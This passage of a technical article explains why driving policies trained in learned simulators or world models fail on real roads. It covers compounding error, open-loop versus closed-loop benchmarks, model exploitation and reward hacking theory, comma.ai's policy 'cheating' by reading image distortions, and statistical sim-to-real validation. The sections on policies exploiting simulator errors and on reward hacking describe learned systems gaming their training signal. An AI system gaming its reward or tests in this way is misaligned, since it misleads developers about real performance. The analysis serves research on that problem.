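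Training a predictor on its own outputs also helped in a task of reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% of characters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, and always supplying the correct one in training, raised this to 83.6%. Using DAgger to train on the classifier's own guesses gave 85.5%. The improvement is modest, but the previous letter was only a small part of the input. Some way into a rollout, a world model works almost entirely from its own output, so the effect there could be much larger, though handwriting is only a rough guide to road scenes.

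When a policy trains inside a world model, the policy's errors and the model's errors can make each other worse. The policy's mistakes lead to situations that were rare in the model's training data, and the model's errors in those situations then cause the policy to make more mistakes. Developers can limit this by keeping rollouts short, but then training leaves out the later consequences of the policy's actions.

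### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

If errors compound, a policy could do well on recorded situations and still drive badly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues checked this in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) by collecting published results from two benchmarks. NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, has the policy plan four seconds ahead from real sensor data and scores the plan against the recorded traffic. Bench2Drive runs the policy in a closed loop in CARLA, with traffic that reacts.

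Wang and colleagues compared the Bench2Drive scores of seven driving methods with their *displacement error*, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one. They reported a rank correlation of −0.36, with p = 0.43. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Low displacement error is good, so if it predicted the Bench2Drive score well, the correlation would be close to −1. The seven pairs of scores they print give an even weaker correlation of about −0.14. But with only seven methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in size to be statistically significant, so displacement error might still have some predictive value that this sample is too small to detect.

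NAVSIM's composite score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (p = 0.002) over eight methods. It is calculated as

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

Here NC is the score for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Because NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, an at-fault crash or a drive off the road can reduce the total to zero. Displacement error, by contrast, is the same whether the car is half a metre off towards a kerb or towards an empty lane.

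Progress predicted the closed-loop score best of the separate parts (0.83). Collision avoidance was a weaker predictor (0.45), probably because all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. Wang and colleagues suggest a "snowball effect". A policy that drives slightly too slowly loses little in a four-second test, but on a full route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

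They say that one method, SafeDrive, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive because it drives slowly. Their own figures make this doubtful. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt had lower progress scores (82.3 and 81.8, compared with SafeDrive's 84.3), yet both beat it in the closed loop. The scoring protocol behind these results also reports slow driving separately from the main score.

The correlation of 0.90 comes from only eight methods, which differ in their sensors and training data as well as in how they plan. Repeated closed-loop runs of the same model can differ by about 5 points. The displacement result comes from a partly different set of methods under another scoring protocol, so the two correlations are not strictly comparable. Both sides of the comparison are benchmarks, so a planner that ranks well on both could still fail in real traffic.

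### Two sources of the gap

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why policies with good open-loop scores do badly in a closed loop. They tested existing policies, most of them trained on NAVSIM's real images, in a simulator built on MetaDrive, with roads and traffic from recorded drives.

One source of the gap is *observation shift*, the difference in appearance between simulated and real images. The researchers measured its effect by changing only the images and keeping the motion of everything in the scene the same, and the planned paths became much worse. They then trained a network to convert the features the policy extracts from one kind of image into those it would extract from the other. This recovered most of the lost planning quality.

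The researchers consider the other source, *objective mismatch*, to be the main one. Open-loop training favours the plan that looks best if the car follows it to the end and nobody reacts. In a closed loop, the car follows only the beginning of each plan before making a new one, and other drivers may respond. To measure the mismatch, the researchers had each policy choose among its candidate plans using first its own learned scores and then the benchmark's true score. The difference in driving performance grew markedly once a run lasted longer than the four-second plan. Because choosing with the true score has an obvious advantage, this growth is better evidence that errors build up than the difference itself.

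DiffusionDriveV2 is an earlier policy, DiffusionDrive, trained further through reinforcement learning with an open-loop reward. This training raised its NAVSIM score, but in BridgeSim with IDM traffic, the newer version scored 31.9 out of 100 and the older one 45.3.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy that works without retraining the policy. It converts the image features, rescores the candidate plans over the next few seconds, and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is better. With IDM traffic, the score rose from 31.9 to 54.0 for DiffusionDriveV2, from 45.3 to 62.7 for DiffusionDrive and from 60.0 to 79.1 for a third policy, RAP. The gains would probably be smaller in a real car, because the remedy relies on an accurate map and known speeds and accelerations for nearby vehicles, and it rates plans with much the same measures that the benchmark uses for the final score.

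In another test, with replayed traffic, the recorded human drives scored 91.1, while the best unmodified policy, OpenPilot, scored 64.8. OpenPilot is from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, which trains its policies in simulation. Objective mismatch includes reacting traffic, frequent replanning and compounding error, and the analysis does not show how much each contributes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same route

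Errors compound because policies do worse in unfamiliar situations. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured how much worse by building 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, averaging 219 metres. The routes in each pair share a location and surrounding traffic, but one includes a change the models did not see in training, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. They ran seven learned models and a rule-based driver three times each.

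| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

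The average relative drop for the learned models was 22.8%. The rule-based driver shows that nearly all the changed routes can be completed, though its developers had extended it to handle them. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop. It receives exact object positions from the simulator instead of having to interpret images, so its problem lies in how it plans. SimLingo had the second largest drop, so its training on unsafe paths in CARLA did not prepare it for objects and layouts it had not encountered there.

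For the four strongest models, a score combining success and driving quality dropped by 7.2% on average when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unusual, but by 53.6% when they needed a new behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. When a wall stood across the road, in most cases with a picture of a road printed on it, all four went from nearly perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, which had lidar, a sensor that measures distance directly.

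The wall comparison exaggerates the effect of unfamiliarity because its familiar route has no obstacle and is therefore easier. Changing a construction site is a fairer test because the car has to go round the site in both versions. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 with the standard layout and 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to go round cones rather than to avoid blocked space.

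Gerstenecker and colleagues found that models in unfamiliar situations mostly kept following the lane instead of stopping or waiting. When vehicles blocked the road, TransFuser++ detected one in its way but still planned to continue at full speed.

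## Why optimisation seeks out a model's errors

Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the policy earns more reward the longer it keeps up its speed. Under full braking the car needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The stopping distance is about 14 metres when μ is 0.8, typical of dry asphalt, and about 29 metres when μ is 0.4, possible on a wet and worn road. Suppose also that the simulator uses 0.8 when the true value is 0.4.

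A cautious policy brakes 40 metres before the lorry and stops with 26 metres to spare in the simulator and 11 on the road. But training rewards later braking, so a policy trained for long enough will end up braking at perhaps 15 metres, which stops it just short of the lorry in the simulator but makes it hit the lorry at about 37 km/h on the road.

The simulator's error was the same in both cases, and it became dangerous only because training pushed the policy up to a limit that the simulator put in the wrong place. Moving the braking point from 40 metres to 29 improves the return both in the simulator and on the road, but moving it from 29 to 14 improves only the simulated return. A developer watching the simulated return would see steady progress throughout training.

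An error in the other direction does much less harm. If the simulator assumed a grip of 0.4 and the real grip was 0.8, the trained policy would brake at 29 metres and lose only a little time. A simulator that is right on average can therefore still be unsafe. If it overstates the grip on half of its bends and understates it on the other half, the policy will take some bends too fast and others too slowly, and the extra caution on the slow bends does not make the fast ones safer.

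### Choosing the best of many policies

Selection alone can make a policy look better than it is. Suppose a developer has 100 equally good versions of a policy and scores each one on its own random sample of simulated scenes. Each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero, so the version with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favour. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 such errors as 5.015 standard deviations. Half of that lies above the average, so the top score is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. If every version's true score is 70 and the standard deviation is 2 points, the winner will score about 75.

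Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard deviations for ten to 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. It shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart. For three options, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction puts it at 0.85 standard deviations if the options are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for options one standard deviation apart, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than they first thought.

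Among equally good candidates, the curse only gives the developer a false expectation, since any other choice would have driven just as well. It can lead to a worse choice when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, 50 cautious versions might have scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, while 50 bold versions are truly 3 points worse but have scores with a standard deviation of 4, because bold driving leads to situations that the simulator models poorly. The best cautious score will be about 2.2 points above the cautious versions' true performance. The best bold score will be about 6 points above that same level, even after subtracting the 3 points, so the developer will usually pick a bold version even though it drives worse.

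Retesting the winning policy on fresh scenes corrects for a lucky score, but it does not help if the simulator has the wrong friction, because the same error affects the fresh scenes too. Reinforcement learning can exploit such an error further than choosing from a fixed list of policies would. It makes each new policy by changing the last one in whatever direction raised the simulated return, so it can keep adjusting the policy until the error inflates the return the most.

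### When the simulator prefers the worse policy

Researchers have described controllers as "exploiting" a model since at least 1996, and the phrase "model exploitation" became established after 2018. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes a way to repair exploited models, uses it in the ordinary sense: a policy finds transitions that the model misjudges, and earns returns there that it cannot earn in reality. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, offer a stricter definition based on rankings. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π on the road and Ĵ(π) for its expected return in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

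J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In the braking example, π brakes at 40 metres and π′ at 15. This definition does not depend on the size of the error in the returns. A simulator that halved every return would still rank all policies correctly, so it would not be exploitable. An error of a fraction of a percent would make a simulator exploitable if it reversed the order of two policies.

Skalse and colleagues had defined *reward hacking* in the same way in 2022, using two reward functions instead of two transition models. In reward hacking, the simulator may predict everything correctly, but the reward doesn't match what the developers want. For example, a policy rewarded for distance covered might circle a roundabout forever. Model exploitation happens when the simulator predicts the wrong consequences, even though the reward is correct.

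Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that any case of model exploitation can also be written as a case of reward hacking. The proof keeps the road's true transitions and constructs a faulty reward function that rewards the state-action pairs π′ visits more than π does. The reverse does not hold, as a simple example shows. Suppose one policy always accelerates, another always brakes, and the reward depends only on which pedal is pressed. Wrong transitions cannot change how these two policies rank, but a wrong reward can. A perfect world model would end model exploitation but leave reward hacking unchanged.

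It can be hard to tell which of the two has happened. DiffusionDriveV2's extra training raised its open-loop score and lowered its closed-loop score in BridgeSim. That could be because the open-loop test assumes that nobody reacts to the car, which is an error about consequences, or because the two tests score driving somewhat differently.

### Why an imperfect model reverses some pair

The main theorem of Bhamidipaty and colleagues is that a simulator is exploitable on any policy set containing an open subset, unless it gives every policy the same return or ranks all the policies exactly as the road does. A policy set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every slight variation of it, where a variation may change the probability of any action in any state.

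A small change to a driving policy, such as braking a little earlier in one situation or keeping further left in another, can affect both its return on the road and its return in the simulator. Each return has a *gradient*, the direction of change that raises it fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the simulated return and lowers the real one. A small change in the opposite direction does the reverse, so whichever of the two resulting policies scores higher in the simulator scores lower on the road.

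The only way to avoid this is for both gradients to point in the same direction at every policy where they can be compared. All policies would then rank the same in the simulator as on the road, a case the theorem already excludes. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that aligned gradients imply identical rankings. It relies on the expected return being a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. If the gradients of two such functions line up throughout one small region, they line up everywhere.

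The theorem rules out a simulator that developers might have hoped for, one that misses some differences between policies but never ranks a pair in the wrong order. Otherwise it is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests, because a simulator whose ranking differs from the road's must already rank some pair differently. The theorem still applies even if the set contains only policies whose return is close to the best possible, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

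The theorem does not limit how small or rare the reversals may be. The reversed pair could be two policies that differ by a centimetre in lane position. Training also doesn't necessarily go wrong when a reversed pair is nearby. It follows the simulator's gradient, and if this is less than 90 degrees away from the road's gradient, a small enough step also improves real driving. Training starts to make real driving worse when the angle exceeds 90 degrees, as it does once the braking point is closer than 29 metres. This tolerance for error in the gradient may be why training in imperfect simulators works as well as it does. Early in training, a policy gains most by staying on the road and not hitting things, which helps both in the simulator and on real roads. Gains that exist only in the simulator matter more once the policy has made the others.

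Some policy sets also fall outside the theorem. A developer comparing two releases, for example, has only two policies, and an imperfect simulator may well rank them correctly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues could not find a simple condition that guarantees a useful, unexploitable model for a finite set of policies, and they leave the question open.

Driving networks are probably outside the theorem too. There are far more possible traffic situations than a network has weights, so training cannot adjust the action in each situation separately, and the policies the network can represent contain no open subset. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that, under such a restriction, a wrong model can still rank every policy correctly. Their example has three states and includes only policies that choose the first of two actions with the same probability in every state. The ranking of these policies stayed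 the same when they mixed 30% random transitions into the true model. But restricting the policy does not always make it safe. The braking policy had only one adjustable number, the distance at which it braked, and tuning that number was enough to exploit the wrong friction.

### How far ahead a policy can safely plan

Since small reversals may not matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version with a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if the road prefers π by more than ε and the simulator prefers π′ by more than ε. They then derive a *safe horizon*, the longest effective horizon at which no such reversal is possible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the simulator's largest one-step error, meaning the greatest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states, for any state and any action. The safe horizon is

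H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1, the most that a policy can earn in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Largest one-step error δ | Safe horizon in steps (ε = 1) | Driving time at ten steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1 seconds |
| 0.001 | about 33 | 3.3 seconds |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 10 seconds |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 | 100 seconds |

Planning ten times as far ahead thus requires a simulator about a hundred times as accurate.

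The formula comes from the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. The lemma limits how far a policy's return in a model can differ from its return in reality. If the model's rewards are correct, the original limit is γδ/(1 − γ)², which grows with roughly the square of the horizon, much like the εT² bound for imitation. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 99 when δ = 0.01, although the highest possible return is 100. When δ = 0.02 it is 198, which is more than any two returns could differ.

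Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced this overestimate to a form of double counting. The usual proof lets another δ of the probability go wrong at every step, even when the total that has gone wrong would exceed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the *overlap*, the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ of it remains after t steps. For δ = 0.01 and 100 steps, that is 37%. The new limit is

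|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)),

which gives about 50 for δ = 0.01 and 66 for δ = 0.02. No lower limit can hold in general, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it exactly. In driving terms, the real car carries on for ever and earns the full reward at each step, while the modelled car has a chance δ per step of breaking down and earning nothing from then on.

Suppose π outperforms π′ by more than ε on the road, but π′ outperforms π by more than ε in the simulator. The simulator's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. This reversal cannot happen if the lemma bounds every error by ε. Setting the lemma's bound equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the safe horizon, H.

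Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy in the simulator falls short of the best policy on the road by at most twice the limit, because the simulator may overrate the first and underrate the second. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, the loss is at most about 2 out of a possible 100. A simulator can therefore be exploitable in the strict sense and still train a good policy, if it is accurate everywhere.

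Accuracy everywhere is hard to achieve, and the tolerance in the table is also looser than it looks. Suppose a good step earns 1 point and a crash loses 1,000. If these rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ε = 1 equals 1,001 points, so the guarantee still allows a reversal worth an entire crash. Ignoring discounting, ε has to be 0.01 to rule out reversals worth one crash in a hundred runs. At a horizon of 100 steps, δ can then be at most about one in a million.

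Nobody can measure δ for a road, because it is the worst error over every state and action, including ones that the policy never reaches. The mathematics also assumes a finite number of states, all fully visible to the policy, but a car's position is continuous. If a model predicts one exact position and is a millimetre out, it has assigned all its probability to the wrong state, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps. Engineers could make the number of states finite by dividing the road into small cells, but the result would depend on the size of the cells.

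Reversals can be much smaller than the limit. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the two in their three-state problem, with an effective horizon of ten steps. One model had a δ of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. Another had a smaller δ, 0.64, but its largest reversal was 4.35, against a limit of 8.52. The worst one-step error was therefore a poor guide to which model was more exploitable.

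The useful lesson, then, is that longer planning demands much greater accuracy. It would make little sense to calculate H for a driving simulator and set the discount factor accordingly. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) provides some practical support for this lesson. It trains a driving policy on both real transitions and short rollouts from a world model, and performance rose and then fell as the rollouts became longer. However, rollout length is not the same as the effective horizon, and accumulating prediction errors could produce this pattern even without exploitation.

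### A policy that steered by its simulator's distortions

The company comma.ai ran into exploitation in openpilot, its driver-assistance software, which people use in ordinary cars. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan, Hotz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains the policy.

The company had first tried plain imitation of human drivers. On a straight road, a human will most likely carry on straight ahead, whether the car is in the middle of the lane or 10 centimetres off centre. A policy that predicts the most likely human path therefore has no tendency to steer back, and wind or a delay in the steering can gradually carry the car out of its lane. In the 2025 study, a policy trained only on recordings passed 5 of 24 lane-centring tests, while one trained *on-policy*, on the situations its own driving produced, as in DAgger, passed all 24. The policy trained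 on recordings had the lower open-loop error, so a developer relying on that measure would have chosen the policy that failed most of the tests.

On-policy training needs images of the road from positions the human driver never occupied. The company's older simulator made them by *reprojection*. It estimated the distance to everything in a recorded image, calculated how the scene would look from a slightly different position, and filled in the areas the original camera could not see. The recorded human path was the training target, so the policy learned to return to it from wherever the simulated car had drifted.

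As in a replay, the other traffic does not react to the car. Reprojection also handles reflections and night-time lights badly. The company typically kept the simulated car within 4 metres of the recorded position to limit visible faults.

The more serious problem was that the faults in the images revealed the correct steering. When the simulated car was exactly on the path the human had driven, the simulator could show the recorded image unchanged. Away from that path, the image became distorted, and the distortion depended on how far the car had moved and in which direction. The policy could work out the correct steering from the distortion without using the lane, and it did well in the simulator. Real camera images contain no such distortion, so on the road the policy behaved as if it were always on the ideal path and did not make the corrections that simulator training was supposed to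 teach.

Goff and colleagues call this "cheating or shortcut learning". It fits the general idea of model exploitation, because a policy that relied on distortions could do at least as well in the simulator as one that followed the lane, and then drive worse on the road. But the theorem does not cover it, because the theorem assumes that the policy receives the true state, and here the error was in the images, not the predicted motion. The policy was also learning to match a human path instead of maximising a reward. Any training that reduces an error measured in a simulator can find such a shortcut, much as one of Jakobi and colleagues' evolved robots came to depend on turning exactly ninety degrees.

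To fix this, the company restricted the information that reached the part of the policy that chose the path. Engineers first trained a vision network on ordinary recorded images, with a penalty on the amount of information in its output. They then froze this network and trained only the rest of the policy in the simulator. The recorded images were undistorted, so training did little to reward the vision network for using its limited capacity on distortions. The penalty was needed as well as the freezing, because in the company's tests the output of a frozen network trained without it still revealed how the simulator had altered the image. The 2025 study limited the output to roughly 700 bits, whereas an uncompressed colour image of 256 by 128 pixels contains nearly 800,000.

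Such a tight limit can also remove details that matter for driving, such as a faint brake light far ahead. In *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai acknowledges that the risk of cheating restricted the improvements it could make to the policy. In *Autonomy* (2024), Harald Schäfer, the company's head of autonomy, called simulator quality the company's biggest obstacle.

### Replacing the simulator with a world model

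The second simulator in the 2025 study is a world model that generates video from past frames and the car's movements. It also supplies the path that the policy should learn. A model given only past data has the same weakness as plain imitation, so Goff and colleagues also give it frames from a few seconds later in the recording. These frames show where the car has to end up, and the model generates a return to that position. In one demonstration, the researchers moved the car half a metre to the left and compared the world model's recovery with and without the future frames.

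Future frames also make the simulator less like a real road, because the model adjusts events to fit the recorded future. In one of the company's examples, a traffic light turns green to match that future, whereas a real light would change on its own schedule.

comma.ai introduced the world model in two stages. *openpilot 0.10* (comma.ai, 2025) describes a policy trained on paths from the world model but images from reprojection. Version 0.11 took both from the world model, which has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. The older simulator could handle only small changes in speed, and policies trained in it did not reliably reach a sensible speed on the motorway. The company reports that the new policy reaches such a speed much more confidently.

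It also argues that a policy smaller than its learned simulator "won't cheat", but a small policy can still exploit the simulator's errors. For example, a policy whose only adjustable parameter is its braking distance can exploit a simulator of any size if the simulated road has too much grip. The claim is plausible in part, because a small policy has less capacity to memorise a large simulator's peculiarities. Schäfer also expected a generative simulator's faults to be less predictable, and a policy cannot easily infer its position from faults that do not vary regularly with position.

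The new simulator may also have exchanged one kind of error for another. With reprojection, the engineers set the camera's new position exactly and only the image was approximate, but in the world model the movement is approximate too. The company's release notes illustrate how closely the generated video follows a commanded shift of one metre, and report that image quality improves with more data and a larger model. Neither tests whether the policy exploits the remaining errors.

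The evidence from the road is mainly usage data. In 2024, Schäfer reported that openpilot was driving more than half of the miles covered by a fleet of over 10,000 devices. Drivers would soon switch off a system that kept drifting out of its lane, so this is reasonable evidence that the information limit had dealt with the worst of the cheating. It is not evidence for the world model, because the company had not yet used it in a regular release. For version 0.11, the company reports that users of its development version now prefer to let the learned policy control the speed as well, rather than use the older, mostly rule-based cruise control.

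Usage is much weaker evidence about safety. Drivers choose where to switch the system on, and measuring usage as a share of miles gives extra weight to motorways, where cars cover distance quickly. People who install a development version are also likely to be enthusiasts. When the policy makes a mistake, the driver can correct it and switch the system back on, and the trip still adds to the total. The company's usage figures do not include how often drivers had to do this.

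## How far simulated results predict results on the road

comma.ai's usage figures come from cars that customers already drive. To find out before release whether a simulator's results hold on the road, engineers have to run the same event in both settings and compare what happens.

### Running the same test twice

Suppose engineers test a car on a track where a dummy pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. They record how the car approaches, when the dummy moves and how the car responds. They then rebuild the scene in a simulator and run the same driving software in it. They need several runs on the track and in the simulator, because real brakes and sensors vary a little each time, and so do the results of some simulators.

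Engineers can compare a simulated run with a real one by checking whether the camera and lidar signals match, whether the car takes the same path at the same speed, whether it stops at the same distance from the test dummy, and whether it gets the same pass or fail result.

A simulator can agree with track tests most of the time and still have a serious fault. If a car fails 10 of 100 track tests but passes all 100 in simulation, the results agree in 90 tests, yet the simulator has missed every failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the full table of passes and failures and count each kind of disagreement separately.

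A simulator gives false confidence when it misses real failures, and it is hard to measure how many it misses because real failures are scarce. To claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of them, engineers would need 59 failures on the track and a simulator that reproduced every one. Kalra and Paddock used the same calculation for fatal crashes. If the car fails one test in ten, collecting 59 failures takes about 590 track tests.

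A developer choosing between two versions of the software needs only the correct ranking, which a simulator can give even when its scores are wrong. The ranking is harder to get right when the versions differ by less than the simulator's error. Checking it directly means driving every version on real roads, which is expensive. The changes in ranking that Hagedorn and colleagues found, for example, came from comparing two kinds of simulated traffic.

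### Why matching images are not enough

A simulator flaw matters for testing if it changes how the car drives and that change alters the test's verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that each of these effects needs its own evidence.

A car can pass a simulated test that it would fail on the road, even if every simulated image is perfect. Suppose a real car braking from 50 km/h hits the dummy because it needed another half metre to stop. If the simulator leaves out 0.1 seconds of the car's delay, the simulated car starts braking 1.4 metres earlier and stops 0.9 metres short of the dummy. Unrealistic images, in turn, don't always change the result. A simulated pedestrian may look like a plastic doll, but if the software detects it at the same moment as it would a real one, the result may well be the same. People are also poor judges of whether a simulated image matches a real one, because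 a network can respond differently to two images that look alike to a person.

Research has focused more on sensors and perception than on safety outcomes. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 measured sensor signals or perception, 96 measured driving behaviour, 37 measured vehicle dynamics and 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Sixty-one studies covered at least two of these four groups, nine covered at least three, and three covered all four. Only eight studies used pass/fail results or disengagement rates.

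Most of the studies (76%) propose a way to reduce the gap, and 94% report some validation or measurement, though that 94% includes very different kinds of evidence. A direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality appears in 132 studies. Eighty-nine did not test a driving function, so they could not show an effect on its verdicts. Another 15 proposed a remedy without substantively testing whether it worked. Only 55 used a reference in which the scene, the sensing and the vehicle's control were all real.

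Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend paired runs to show that simulated and physical tests give the same pass or fail result. Both runs should use the same software, corresponding scenarios and consistent pass criteria, and the physical measurements should be independent of those used to build or tune the simulator. The researchers also want separate results for routine cases and for cases close to the pass mark. A simulator could match road results on a thousand easy drives and still be unreliable when the car only just stops in time.

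Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with a physical test, because both simulators may contain the same mistake, such as modeling the car with a bicycle model that cannot skid. If a plausible error could turn a pass into a fail, a physical test may be needed to decide the result. Retraining the policy or replacing a sensor model can also make an earlier comparison out of date.

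### Correcting simulated results with road data

Simulated results can be useful even when they are consistently wrong, if engineers can measure the error. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a statistical method called control variates. It combines a small number of drives that have both a road result and a simulated one with a much larger sample of simulated drives.

Let F be a road measurement, such as the closest distance to another vehicle during a drive, and G the simulated value for the same drive. There are n paired drives and k further drives with only a simulated value, G′. The estimate of the average road value is

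μ̂ = (1/n) Σ(Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ,

where β determines how much weight the simulated results get. The best choice is β = [k/(n + k)] × Cov(F, G)/Var(G), so the weight is larger when the simulated and road values rise and fall together.

Suppose 100 paired drives have an average closest distance of 10 metres on the road and 12 metres in the simulator, and 900 further simulated drives average 11 metres. The simulator gives larger distances than the road, but that error affects both simulated averages, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining 1-metre difference suggests that the 100 road drives happened to be easier than usual. If road and simulated distances have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, β, the weight given to that difference, is 0.81. The corrected estimate is 10 − 0.81 × (12 − 11), or 9.19 metres.

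The variance of this estimate is

Var(μ̂) = [Var(F)/n] × [1 − ρ²k/(n + k)],

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. Var(F)/n is the variance from the road drives alone, and the second bracket is the share of it that remains after the correction. In the example this share is 1 − 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.271, so the variance falls by 73%. Without the simulator, the same precision would take 369 road drives.

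| Correlation ρ | Share of variance remaining | Road drives needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 27.1% | 369 |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 129 |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 101 |

Luo and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, tested the method on real driving, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For junctions, they used 138 paired drives and 781 additional simulated ones. The correlation between the real and simulated values of the closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995, and the correction reduced the variance of the estimated average by 82.9%. It would have taken 807 road drives to get the same variance without simulation. With these sample sizes, even a perfect correlation could have reduced the variance by only 85%.

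The correlation was probably so high because the simulator rebuilt the same drives that produced the road results, with the same policy driving. If the simulated car stays near its recorded path, the recording largely determines how close it comes to other vehicles. Results for a policy that drives differently would depend more on the simulator's own predictions, so the correlation might be much lower.

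A test on a four-legged robot shows how little the method achieves with a poor simulator. The researchers measured how closely the robot kept to a commanded velocity in 200 paired trials and 400 simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, so the method reduced the variance of the estimate by about 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a function that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. At that correlation, 145 pairs give the same precision as 200 real trials. The 50 training pairs bring the total to 195, so the method saved only five real trials.

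The rate of rare failures is even harder to estimate. Suppose a car fails in one of every 1,000 road drives, and the simulator reproduces every failure but also produces nine false alarms for each one. The correlation between road and simulated failures is only 0.31, so even unlimited simulated drives would reduce the variance of the estimated failure rate by just 10%. Such a simulator may be valuable for finding faults but do little to improve an estimate of how often the car fails.

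The road sample may also contain no failures. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, there is an 87% chance that 138 drives will all succeed. The method then estimates β as zero and gives a failure rate of zero with zero variance, whatever happened in the simulator. Luo and colleagues limit their claims to average performance and leave rare, extreme outcomes to future work. The method also assumes that all the drives are random samples of the driving being assessed, but test teams often seek out dangerous situations.

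### Predicting driving from recordings

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tried to predict how well a policy drives from recorded data alone, for which plain displacement error is a poor guide. They give an error more weight when the policy is uncertain, on the theory that these are the moments when it is likely to go wrong in a closed loop. For each recorded moment i, they compute the policy's error Lᵢ and its uncertainty uᵢ, and then average

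uᵢ^γ × Lᵢ

over the recordings, where γ controls how much the uncertainty counts. The full metric is a weighted sum of such averages for different measures of error. To estimate u, they run the network several times on the same input with random parts switched off, and measure how much its outputs vary.

One study tested 82 versions of TransFuser, an imitation-trained policy, on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator averaging 1.5 kilometres. The strength of the correlation between an uncertainty-based metric and the driving score was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best existing metric. It rose to 0.80 when the uncertainty came from several separately trained models instead. Two older metrics that ignore small steering errors reached 0.22 and 0.56, although they had done well in an earlier study with simpler towns and no penalty for collisions.

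These correlations may not hold for competing policies. The 82 versions differ in network size, sensors, training time and how much of the network the researchers randomly switched off during driving. Many are therefore deliberately weakened copies of one policy, which are probably easier to tell apart than competing policies of similar quality. Aich and colleagues also optimised the weights in the metric. If they did so on the same 82 versions, the correlation would probably be lower on new ones.

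It is also unclear how much each policy's own uncertainty contributes. When the researchers applied one model's uncertainties to all the versions, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that model had trained. The improvement may therefore come mainly from giving difficult scenes more weight.

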